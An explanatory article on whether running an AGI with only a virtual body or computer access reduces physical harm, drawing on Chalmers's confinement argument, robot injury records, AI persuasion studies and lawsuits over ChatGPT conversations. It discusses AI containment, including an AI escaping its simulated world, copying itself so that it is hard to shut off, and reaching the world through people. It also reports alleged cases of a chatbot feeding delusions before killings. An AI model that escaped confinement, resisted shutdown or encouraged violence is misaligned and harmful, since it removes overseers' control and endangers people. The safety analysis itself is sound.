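# Running an AGI with only a virtual body to limit physical harm

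## What is an AGI with only a virtual body?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Instead of housing it in a robot, its developers could give it a simulated body in a simulated world, or no body in the ordinary sense and only a computer to work with. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 for using simulated worlds as a safety measure. A system without arms, wheels or motors cannot itself strike or crush anyone, even if it makes a mistake, has goals its developers do not want, or is controlled by an attacker. How much this limits harm depends a good deal on what "virtual body" means, because the phrase covers systems that differ greatly in how much they can affect the outside world.

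### General intelligence without a body

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. The cognitive definition above is close to the one that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws from the technical literature. The best-known alternative, in OpenAI's charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two definitions differ in what they imply about bodies. Much paid work involves lifting, driving, cooking and nursing, and the charter does not specify whether a system has to do any of it.

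Under the cognitive definition, an AGI does not need a body. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves motor skills and touch out of its tasks because it aims to measure a mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues similarly held in 2023 that physical abilities make a system more general, but that a system can be general without them. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for a general intelligence that acts effectively across physical tasks and bodies. The word "Physical" would be redundant if AGI already implied a body.

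*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement that ranks mental work above manual work, and that physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, go further and argue that general intelligence cannot emerge without embodiment. They define embodiment as engagement with "a physical or virtual environment", so a simulated body could technically meet their requirement. But it could not convince them, and they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has successfully run a robot in the real world for a long period under uncontrolled conditions.

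### Three arrangements

A system has only a virtual body when it has no physical actuators of its own, meaning devices such as motors or valves that turn a signal into movement or some other physical effect. Its virtual body is whatever it senses and acts with instead. This definition is broader than the usual one. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) refers to agents with a "physical or virtual body", where the virtual ones are game characters, virtual idols and the like. The definition here also includes an AI that has no on-screen figure and works through a keyboard, a web browser and a mail account, because people who propose withholding a robot body often have that kind of system in mind.

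This section distinguishes three arrangements. A sealed virtual world is a simulated environment whose only intended link to the outside is that its operators watch it. In a shared virtual world, the system meets and talks with human users. A computer-only agent also has no robot body, but it acts on the real world through a computer, usually one with internet access.

| Arrangement | What it can sense | What it can act on | Whom it can talk to |
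|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed virtual world | Simulated surroundings | Simulated objects | Nobody outside; operators watch but do not answer |
| Shared virtual world | Simulated surroundings, and what users do and say there | Simulated objects, and what users see and hear | The users who enter that world |
| Computer-only agent | Files, web pages, messages, sound, video, readings from connected devices | Files, software, online services, and machines that take commands from a computer | Anyone with a mail address, an account or a telephone |

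In a world shared with users, an agent's body is largely for their benefit. *CEAA* (2026) describes an embodied agent as one with a visible, typically human-like presence in a 2D or 3D world, which has to coordinate speech, behaviour and animation in real time. It cites research that found this presence significantly affects how much users trust the agent and how intelligent they think it is. A sealed world has no users for the body to affect in this way.

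### Moving a box

Suppose someone tells the system to move a box across a room.

A robot has to turn the request into forces. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. The system can send a position, velocity or torque to each joint, or it can set a target for the hands and feet and leave a controller to compute the joint commands. Either way, motors swing the arm and move the box, and the arm will hit a child standing in its path.

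An avatar can receive the same request as a robot through much the same software. *Crystal Cassie* (Santore and Shapiro, 2003) describes an agent with three layers, which handle reasoning, skills, and motors and sensors, "real or simulated". Their group had also run a version of Cassie on a commercial robot. In the simulated version, the bottom layer sends requests, such as turning a motor on, forward or backward, to a separate program that contains the body and the rooms and works out what happens. If Cassie is up against a table, a request to go forward has no effect. The distance covered may differ from the distance requested, because the designers wanted some of a real robot's uncertainty. When the movement ends, the program returns a short message that the action is complete.

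Cassie could turn, walk, look, find an object and go to it, but it would have needed another action to push a box. With that action, it could have changed the box's coordinates in the computer's memory and the picture on a screen, but nothing in the room around the computer would have moved. Whether an agent's body is virtual or physical depends on what its commands are connected to, and a designer can change that connection while leaving most of the reasoning layer alone. A user shared Cassie's world in a limited way, by typing sentences to the agent and reading its replies. A user who watched the box move might go and move a real one, but any physical effect would then come through the user's actions.

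The computer-only agent has neither a physical arm nor a virtual one. It can change the box's entry in an inventory file, but that doesn't move the box. To move the real box, it can write to the warehouse, book a courier, or send an automated vehicle if the warehouse runs them and the agent has access to their software. A porter or a machine that belongs to somebody else then lifts the box.

Programs without bodies have had small physical effects for decades. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, that acted through programs for mail, file transfer and remote login. If a user wanted a file printed on any free printer in the building, the softbot looked up the list of printers, checked each until it found a free one, and printed the file there.

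### Kinds of harm and kinds of failure

Direct physical harm is injury or damage that a system does with actuators its operators gave it, such as the arm hitting the child. Mediated physical harm is injury or damage that the system causes through people, or through machines that nobody gave it. The wearable assistants in *Embodied AI Agents* are a mild example. They plan real-world tasks and tell the wearer what to do and when, so a bad instruction about a ladder or a gas stove could injure someone.

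By definition, a system with only a virtual body cannot do direct physical harm. If an engineer connects a laboratory arm to a computer-only agent as a standing tool, the agent gains a physical actuator and no longer has only a virtual body, even if its software is unchanged. If the agent instead finds the arm on a network, logs in with a stolen password and injures a technician, the harm is mediated. The distinction matters to whoever has to prevent the injury, because connecting the arm was a decision that someone could reverse, and there may be no such decision when the agent gains access by itself.

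Harm of either kind can happen in three ways. In an accident, the system tries to do what its users want but makes a mistake, as when the robot hits the child because its camera failed to detect them. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users do not want, and may hit the child because the child is in its way. A compromised system is one that an unauthorized person has stolen, hijacked or manipulated. It may be working exactly as designed, but it is carrying out the attacker's intentions. Removing the robot's arm prevents the blow in all three cases, but only in the last two does the system or the attacker have a reason to look for another way to cause harm.

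The line between accident and misalignment is not always sharp. Etzioni and Weld imagined telling the softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent and having it delete irreplaceable files without backing them up. Its planning method guarantees that a plan achieves the stated goal, but many plans do so, and the guarantee doesn't cover their different side effects. The program followed the instruction, which left out something the user cared about. "Accident" seems the better word as long as the program has no aim of its own that would survive a correction. Much serious harm, like the loss of these files, is not physical.

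In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew a similar line between an AI with hostile aims of its own and an obedient AI that people misuse. But his misuse category includes a dictator or rogue company that built the system and controls it from the start, and such a system has not been compromised. He does not list accidents as a separate category.

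### Where virtual bodies came from

AI researchers were using simulated bodies well before 2010, for reasons that had little to do with safety. They were debating whether a mind needs a body at all. Goertzel argued in *Post-Embodied AI* (2004) that a body is not strictly necessary for general intelligence, but that it makes teaching a young system so much easier that trying to do without one would be foolish. A system that has seen, grabbed and thrown apples knows many things about them that nobody would manage to write down, and steering a body toward simple goals is good practice for planning.

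Goertzel complained that work on robot cognition tended to get stuck on engineering and tuning and never explored the cognitive side very far, whereas simulated worlds were "a lot easier to play with". He cited Crystal Cassie and a project in which John Laird was using an AI system called SOAR to control agents in 3D games. Goertzel's own team began putting its system, Novamente, into a simulation in May 2004, using the same open-source game engine as Cassie.

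Goertzel thought the simulated worlds of the time were too simple, and wanted to add real-world perception, conversation with people and large stores of prepared knowledge. He was not trying to confine anything, and the essay contains no safety argument. Santore and Shapiro had the narrower aim of testing a theory of how an agent decides whether an object is the one it saw before or another that looks just like it. To model the agent on human performance, they had 69 people perform the same kinds of task in the same simulated rooms, counting and following identical robots.

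Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, also recommended software robots over mobile ones because they took relatively little money, effort and expertise to develop and test, and because they spared researchers the difficult side issues of physical environments. A year later he and Weld added the advantage that software environments, unlike simulated worlds, were "real", which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a system from affecting the world.

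In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to formalize the notion of harm and how an agent could avoid it without an impractical amount of computation. They wanted the softbot to refuse destructive changes and to tidy up after itself. The softbot had no body from the start, but they looked for safety in its rules for choosing a plan and did not treat the lack of a body as a protection.

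### "Powerful AI" in Amodei's sense

Amodei uses a definition from an earlier essay to describe a computer-only agent he calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has all the interfaces of a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet. It can work on a task for hours, days or weeks without supervision. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the slowness of the physical world may limit them.

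The system Amodei describes has no physical embodiment apart from "living on a computer screen", but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design robots for its own use. It can also give people directions, order materials and direct experiments.

In the strict sense, Amodei's system has only a virtual body if it can reach a laboratory's robots but nobody has assigned them to it. If the laboratory sets up the robots as the system's regular tools, the system has physical actuators, even if they are in a different building from its processors. Amodei does not draw this distinction, and he hardly needs to, since he is asking what the system could bring about rather than what belongs to it. The wording matters more for a safety rule. A rule that said only "no robot body" would allow both Amodei's system, which could book a courier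 to move a real box in most cities, and a mind in a sealed simulation, which could not get the box moved at all.

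## Why would a virtual body reduce physical harm, and by how much?

Chalmers began with a practical difficulty. Even developers who have done their best to build a benign AI will want to check that they succeeded before they let it loose, and they have to keep it somewhere while they check. He suggested a virtual world. He did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI with a physical body shares an environment with people and may compete with them for physical resources such as space and energy.
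2. It can also act on people physically, and so may injure them.
3. An AI in a virtual world can do neither directly, however freely it acts among simulated objects.
4. While it is there, its developers can watch how it behaves in many different settings before they decide whether to give it access to the outside.
5. So developers take less risk if they build their first such systems in virtual worlds than if they build them in physical bodies, even though the method is not foolproof.

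The conclusion compares a system in a virtual world with one in a physical body, so it can be true even if both are dangerous. Chalmers conceded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would, though he had more hope for the early stages. The argument also doesn't indicate how much safer the virtual system is, since it would hold whether harm fell by one percent or ninety-nine.

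The third premise depends heavily on the word "directly". For resources, the difference between a virtual and a physical body is smaller than it looks, because a virtual world runs on computers that take up floor space and draw electricity. Chalmers himself warned that simulating something like a whole physical world would need an enormous amount of processing. But the operators of a simulation control its supply by deciding how many machines it runs on, whereas a robot could plug itself in. For injuries, the difference is sharp, because a system without actuators cannot hit anyone.

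The fourth premise is about simulation and has little to do with the missing body. A computer-only agent that answers customers' mail from its first day gets no trial period in simulated settings. Supporters of such an agent can cite what Chalmers wrote about bodies, but he had a sealed world in mind and expected part of the safety to come from that isolation.

He also considered leaving the AI in a physical body and limiting its strength and its need for resources, although even a weak, slow robot can knock somebody down a flight of stairs. He thought these limits might reduce the risks, but that it made sense to look for a way to avoid sharing a physical environment at all.

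### The claim that virtual agents do only non-physical harm

In *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024) divide AI agents into virtual ones, which produce things like text, images and music, and physical ones, which move a robot arm or steer a vehicle. A virtual agent may flatter its users or leak copyrighted material, but they consider its risks "generally confined to non-physical harms".

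Chalmers could be right even if systems without bodies hurt a great many people, as long as the same systems would have hurt more if they had bodies. Such harm would disprove Jabbour and Janapa Reddi's claim that a virtual agent's impact stays in the digital realm. They infer this from the point that the agent's actions do not directly influence the physical world, but it doesn't follow, since a person can read a text and act on it. Their paper is about robots, mentions virtual agents mainly as a contrast, and offers no data on the harm that such agents have done. The agents they describe can also do much less than one that sends mail and spends money. The claim may fairly describe most chatbots and image generators of 2024 and still be a poor guide to a computer-only AGI.

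They also count training in simulation as physical agency if the trained agent will later run in the real world. Their reassuring sentence would therefore not cover a virtual body used to prepare an agent for a physical one.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on AI that acts in the physical world, says more carefully that virtual AI can also cause harm, for instance through misinterpreted goals, "but not directly in the physical world". This is close to Chalmers's third premise, and it does not rule out indirect physical harm.

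### A simple model of the reduction

How much safer a system becomes without a body depends on how much harm it could have done by other means. Let R be the physical harm one expects from a system with a robot body over some period, for example in serious injuries per year, with each possible event weighted by its probability. Then

R = D + P + M

where D is direct harm, P is harm through people, and M is harm through machines that nobody gave the system. Taking away the body removes D, but a share of it, s, may come back by another route. The harm that remains is sD + P + M, so the reduction as a fraction of the original total is

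D(1 − s) / R

The numbers in this table are invented, and only show how the formula behaves.

| D | P | M | R with a body | s | Harm without a body | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1/3 | 6 | 40% |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 24 | 20% |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 1/3 | 26 | 13% |

When P is 3 and M is 1, removing the body prevents 60 percent of the harm if none of it reroutes and 40 percent if a third does (s = 1/3). When P and M are both 12 and a third reroutes, the reduction is only 13 percent. The restriction prevents four injuries in both cases where a third reroutes, but the percentage is lower in the second because there is much more harm that the restriction doesn't affect. A safety official deciding whether preventing four injuries justifies the restriction might reasonably ignore the percentage.

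In these terms, Jabbour and Janapa Reddi claim that P, M and s are all close to zero, so removing the body prevents nearly all physical harm. Chalmers's comparison holds as long as there is some direct harm to remove and s is below 1, so it is compatible with any reduction above zero. Where a particular AGI falls between the two depends on how well it can work through people and whether it can get into other people's machines.

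The fraction of harm prevented probably shrinks as systems improve. A more capable AI is likely to be better at persuading people and breaking into machines, which raises P and M, and at finding substitutes for a missing arm, which raises s. Its D may also fall if better perception prevents collisions. The restriction would therefore help most, in relative terms, while systems are still fairly clumsy, which fits Chalmers's greater hope for the early stages.

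### Accidents and deliberate harm

The value of s depends mostly on why the harm would have happened. For accidents, s is zero or close to it, because neither the AGI nor any person would look for another way to cause harm that was unintended.

A misaligned AGI without a physical body may look for other ways to act on the physical world, and whether it finds any depends on what it can access. It might have none if it is confined to a sealed virtual world, but an agent that acts only through a computer has many to try if it has an email account and a budget.

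Attackers also have resources outside the system, so someone determined to injure a particular worker can use a car instead of the AI. R leaves that injury out because it counts only harm done through the system. A calculation for society as a whole ought to treat the injury as rerouted rather than prevented. s is low for opportunists, who might hijack a robot because it was easy but would not try anything harder.

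The overall s is an average over all these cases, weighted by how much direct harm each would have caused. Take the six direct injuries in the table, and suppose that four would have been accidents and two deliberate. If no accident reroutes and every deliberate injury does, then

s = (4 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 1/3

which is the value in the table. All four of the injuries that the restriction prevents are accidents. If all six had been deliberate and the system or the attacker had found a substitute every time, removing the body would have prevented nothing.

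Two of the model's assumptions favor the restriction. The first is that a rerouted injury is no worse than the one it replaces. But a robot can reach only the people near it, and a system that has to cause harm another way might find one that reaches more people. If the substitute is bad enough, s rises above 1 and removing the body increases the total harm. The second assumption is that P and M stay fixed apart from deliberate rerouting. But a company barred from using an AI-controlled robot to carry its boxes might have the AI direct porters instead, and then more of the system's ordinary mistakes would reach people as bad instructions.

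### Injuries from robots at work

Official records give some idea of D for existing robots, almost all of which are far simpler than an AGI. The longest series comes from the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. He searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "autonomous", then read the accounts to confirm that each case involved a robot.

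In 32 of the 41 deaths, according to the accounts, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the worker. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Of the 17 workers whose specific task was recorded, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

Layne also describes some deaths that were investigated individually. One worker was trying to remove debris from a driverless, laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. In another case, a light sensor was tripped by mistake and a robotic platform hit the victim. Nobody had properly cut the power to either machine. Both deaths were accidents, with no hostile goal or attacker involved, and the first could not have happened without the forklift's motor.

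Robots also injure people without killing them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe injury reports submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to identify 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

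Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, found a similar pattern in 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019. In 191 of these, a machine trapped or crushed part of the operator's body, and 134 were collisions or impacts. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent of the accidents. Another 46 percent happened while the robot was in operation, but typically when the operator was doing something unusual, such as removing foreign matter without stopping the machine properly. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour. Whether the operator or the machine was at fault hardly affects an estimate of what a virtual body prevents, because an operator's carelessness can't lead to a robot injury if there is no physical robot.

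The largest set of records, with 1,076 claims, comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). About 85 percent of the claims were for medical costs alone, with no more than seven days off work. Six were for permanent total disability and one was for a death. Many of the injuries were not direct harm in the sense used here. There were 222 claims for overexertion and similar strains, which included lifting parts into a robot by hand, and 114 for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases the robot was not powered. A better estimate of direct harm would be the 445 claims (41 percent) in which an object or piece of equipment struck the worker (301) or caught or squeezed them (144), though some of those objects may not have been robots.

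None of these counts is complete. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from the US occupational safety research institute NIOSH, points out that a standard classification for robot injuries would help investigators find them. Keyword searches also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also an employee who died of natural causes in 2023. The studies also cover people at work, so they miss most of the people a driverless car might hit on a public road.

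Even so, the deaths that Layne found come to only about 1.6 a year in the whole United States. They stayed roughly level from one five-year period to the next, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Comparing American deaths with worldwide installations is rough, but it doesn't suggest that deaths rise in proportion to the number of robots. In Ohio, claims fell by 51 percent over twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards and better designs may have helped. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarded cells and a complete shutdown before anyone enters to do non-routine work. Developers can evidently reduce D without removing the body.

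These injury records are hard to apply to an AGI in a robot body. Most of the deaths that Layne found appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which mainly work in cages or cells away from people. In Ohio, about three-quarters of the claims involved robotic arms that shared a workspace with people. An AGI's robot might work in a kitchen around children, who have no training in keeping clear of a moving arm, but it might also notice a hand that a welding robot would not. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries increasing after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, while the Ohio figures point the other way. The records do establish that a strong moving machine can injure a person within its reach without any intelligence or malice, but we can't determine the value of D from them.

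A small chance of a very large disaster could also outweigh these figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million people, by working through people or connected machines. That adds ten expected deaths a year to P or M, more than six times the American average for robot deaths at work, even though in almost every year such a disaster would kill nobody. People can therefore agree on all the injury records and still disagree about whether the body matters much, if some worry mainly about catastrophe and others about injuries such as crushed hands.

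Robots also prevent harm. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, researchers who used OSHA injury data for 2005 to 2011 found that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. If a rule against robot bodies sends people back to lifting castings and handling hot metal, their injuries count against the rule, and R doesn't include them. This is a serious objection to a ban on all robots, but a weaker one to a rule that applies only to AGI, because a factory could keep running its existing robots with the simpler software they use now.

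### Errors and attacks in newer robots

The injury records contain little about robots that run on large AI models, which can take instructions in ordinary language and plan their own movements, but researchers have surveyed how these robots fail. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these robots operate as a loop. The robot combines a user's request with its memory and sensor readings to build a picture of its surroundings. It uses that picture to make a plan, then turns the plan into a command. The command moves the robot and changes the surroundings, and the sensors pick up the change. Because each movement affects the next observation, a small early error can grow over a long task until the robot drops something or runs into somebody.

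A model that only writes text can make the same reasoning mistakes as one with a physical body, but Liu and colleagues write that its harmful output "typically remains in the information domain". Removing the physical body breaks the link between command and physical movement, but it doesn't correct errors in the steps before that. A system that mistakes a person for a coat rack will still do so in a simulation, but the person it walks into will be simulated.

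In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort the dangers by the part of the system where they arise. Faults in perception can lead to navigation failures, faults in planning to collisions, and faults in action and interaction to physical injury. They argue that every added capability brings new weaknesses, and that trouble in one part can spread to the others. They also list physical damage from agents that misuse their tools, so even on their account some of the danger comes from what a system can command, whether or not it has limbs.

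Perlo and colleagues describe accidents that robots might cause. A humanoid robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it did not predict what would happen next. A group of robots stuck in a jam might run people over while trying to free themselves. Robots that learned in simulation may also behave differently in a real building, a problem called the reality gap. A system's good record in a virtual body is therefore only partial evidence of how it would behave in a physical one.

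Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have manipulated the AI models that control some robots into physically dangerous behaviour. Without a robot, that danger disappears, though an attacker who gains control of the system may still have other uses for it.

The number of papers does not measure the danger. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and warn that such counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks happen. The surveys give good reason to think that errors and attacks can cause collisions, but the evidence on how often this happens still comes from older and simpler machines.

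### Would a physical body be safer?

Some people would turn Chalmers's argument around. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a body may be a natural safety device. To move a cup, a person has to send nerve signals, contract muscles and overcome inertia, and these steps put a buffer between wanting and doing. A body also ties its owner to one place and one stream of experience. As developers make AI lighter and spread it across networks, they may be removing limits that kept intelligence comprehensible and its power manageable. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* raises the question of whether researchers should treat embodiment as a deliberate constraint, though it doesn't recommend confining every AGI to a humanoid robot.

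This is partly right, but much of the buffer comes from the physical world and would exist without the virtual body. A real cup has the same inertia whatever moves it, and a computer-only agent that hires a courier has to wait for the courier. Amodei similarly wrote that the slowness of the physical world may limit the fast-thinking AI copies he describes. But a computer-only agent can hire a hundred couriers at once, which gives it an advantage over a robot limited to its own arms.

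Keeping a machine in one place where it is easy to find also protects people less than one might hope. Stationary robots, such as those bolted to a factory floor, were involved in 83 percent of the deaths that Layne found. Bolting them down limited how many people they could reach, but it did not protect the workers who came close to fix them. In the first robot death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept running, and no one found him for another 30 minutes.

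The main problem with this view is that giving a system a body does not confine it to that body. The software that controls a robot can run on a distant server, and its owners can copy it. A robot with an internet connection can write to people and try to get into other machines just as a computer-only agent can, and it can also act physically. In the model, the body adds D and does not change P or M. The limits that *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* describes as valuable come from keeping a system on one machine and off the network, which developers can do with or without a robot.

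The view does hold for one comparison. A robot whose software runs entirely on board, with no network connection, might well be safer than a computer-only agent with free access to the internet. With invented numbers again, the robot might have D = 6, P = 1 and M = 0, for a total of 7, while the agent has D = 0, P = 12 and M = 12, for a total of 24. A regulator who banned the robot and allowed the agent would have picked the more dangerous system. But the two systems differ in both body and network access. If the developers put the offline robot's mind in a sealed virtual world instead, they remove the direct harm and keep the isolation, which is the arrangement Chalmers recommended.

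In an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI in physical machines, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest that embodiment may make a system much harder to roll back, sandbox or shut off, though they say the safety implications are largely unknown. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, and sandboxing means confining it to an environment where its mistakes do no damage. A simulation would help with both. If a simulated robot drops a simulated patient, its operators can restore a saved copy, but they can't undo a real patient's fall. The benefit for shut-off is less clear. Cutting a robot's power may be simple, though it could injure someone the robot is carrying down a staircase. A computer-only agent that has copied itself elsewhere could be much harder to stop.

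A more ambitious argument for bodies is that having one could give an AI a reason to care about others. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes building mortal and homeostatic agents, which can cease to exist and must keep their internal conditions within certain limits to survive. Such an agent would share an environment with other beings and face the same constraints. It might come to treat their abilities as an extension of its own, and so gain a reason to help them. If that is right, withholding a physical body would remove D but might also make a misaligned AGI more likely, which would raise P and M. The paper offers a framework for studying the idea with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and says only that such agents "may offer" trustworthy alignment. The body also might not have to be physical, since a designer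 could give a simulated agent a battery that runs down and a life that ends.

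## Can such a system cause physical harm through people?

A virtual body does not reduce the harm that a system does through people, so its value depends heavily on how large that harm is. Many people seem to assume that it is small. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay, describes regular encounters with people who are not afraid of a misaligned AGI as long as it has no body. Its short answer to them is that a human dictator couldn't invade a country on his own either. That is true, but an AI with an email account has to find its first helper, whereas a dictator already has soldiers who take his orders.

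How hard it is for a system to cause physical harm through people depends on what it needs them to do. It might talk someone into a harmful act, feed a delusion that ends in violence, hire people for physical jobs, or give technical help to someone who already wants to hurt others. A sealed virtual world blocks all of these routes because the system can't talk to anyone outside, unless it influences the operators who watch it. The other two arrangements don't block most of these routes.

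### Persuasion

Persuading somebody takes little more than a conversation, and current AI systems are good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

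The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
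|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The figures in the last row add up to slightly more than those in the other rows because Hackenburg and colleagues compared the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment.

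The AI's lead seems to come from volume rather than special insight into people. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Operators of a shared virtual world could therefore make the system less persuasive by slowing it down and shortening its messages, but it would still argue as well as a coached champion and would never get tired.

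The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Donating £1 is very different from committing an act of violence. The money was a small bonus, the charity was respectable, and giving carried no risk of prison, injury or guilt. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour low-stakes and say that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher. The effect also faded. When they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers on donations. In the policy experiments,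 the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A plan that required someone to stay convinced for that long would probably need repeated conversations, but the experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect.

An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to how rare individuals will react. Suppose one person in 100,000 would do something terrible after talking to a persuasive AI. A system that talked to ten million people would reach about a hundred of them, but an experiment with 6,923 participants would most likely include none. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to talk people into violence, so the experiments neither establish the danger nor rule it out.

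The donation result applies better to small favours because collecting a parcel or passing on a message, like donating, requires little of a person and looks harmless. If a dangerous plan can be made up of such favours, the system never has to persuade anyone to be violent.

In a shared virtual world, the system can try to persuade other users, and its simulated body may help it win their trust. The extra effect may not be large. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. A computer-only agent can also approach strangers, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that login and identity checks limit whom it can reach.

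### Conversations that ended in injury

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long exchanges with its chatbot, ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT has no body, these cases directly test Jabbour and Janapa Reddi's claim that the risks of virtual agents are generally limited to non-physical harms. The families allege much more than any court decided in the rulings described here.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Her estate has sued separately in state court, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because of her estate's suit. In April 2026 the judge refused,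 without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death. He reasoned that whether it caused Adams's death and whether it caused her son's suicide are not necessarily the same question.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors have charged with the murders, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin in October 2026. A victim's family alleges in a lawsuit that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the shooting (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). Prosecutors believe the chatbot advised him on practical details of the attack, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (2026). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation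 into OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. It has since asked the court to throw out the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The court could dismiss the suit because OpenAI had no such duty, without deciding whether the conversations contributed to the shooting.

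In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for this in April. His apology does not establish that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. Seven families have sued OpenAI, alleging a different failure from the one it admitted. Gold counted at least ten suits against the company by May 2026 from families who said that someone had harmed themselves or others after using the chatbot.

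More lawsuits have followed. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The growing number of suits does not make any single allegation more likely to be true, especially since publicity encourages people to file.

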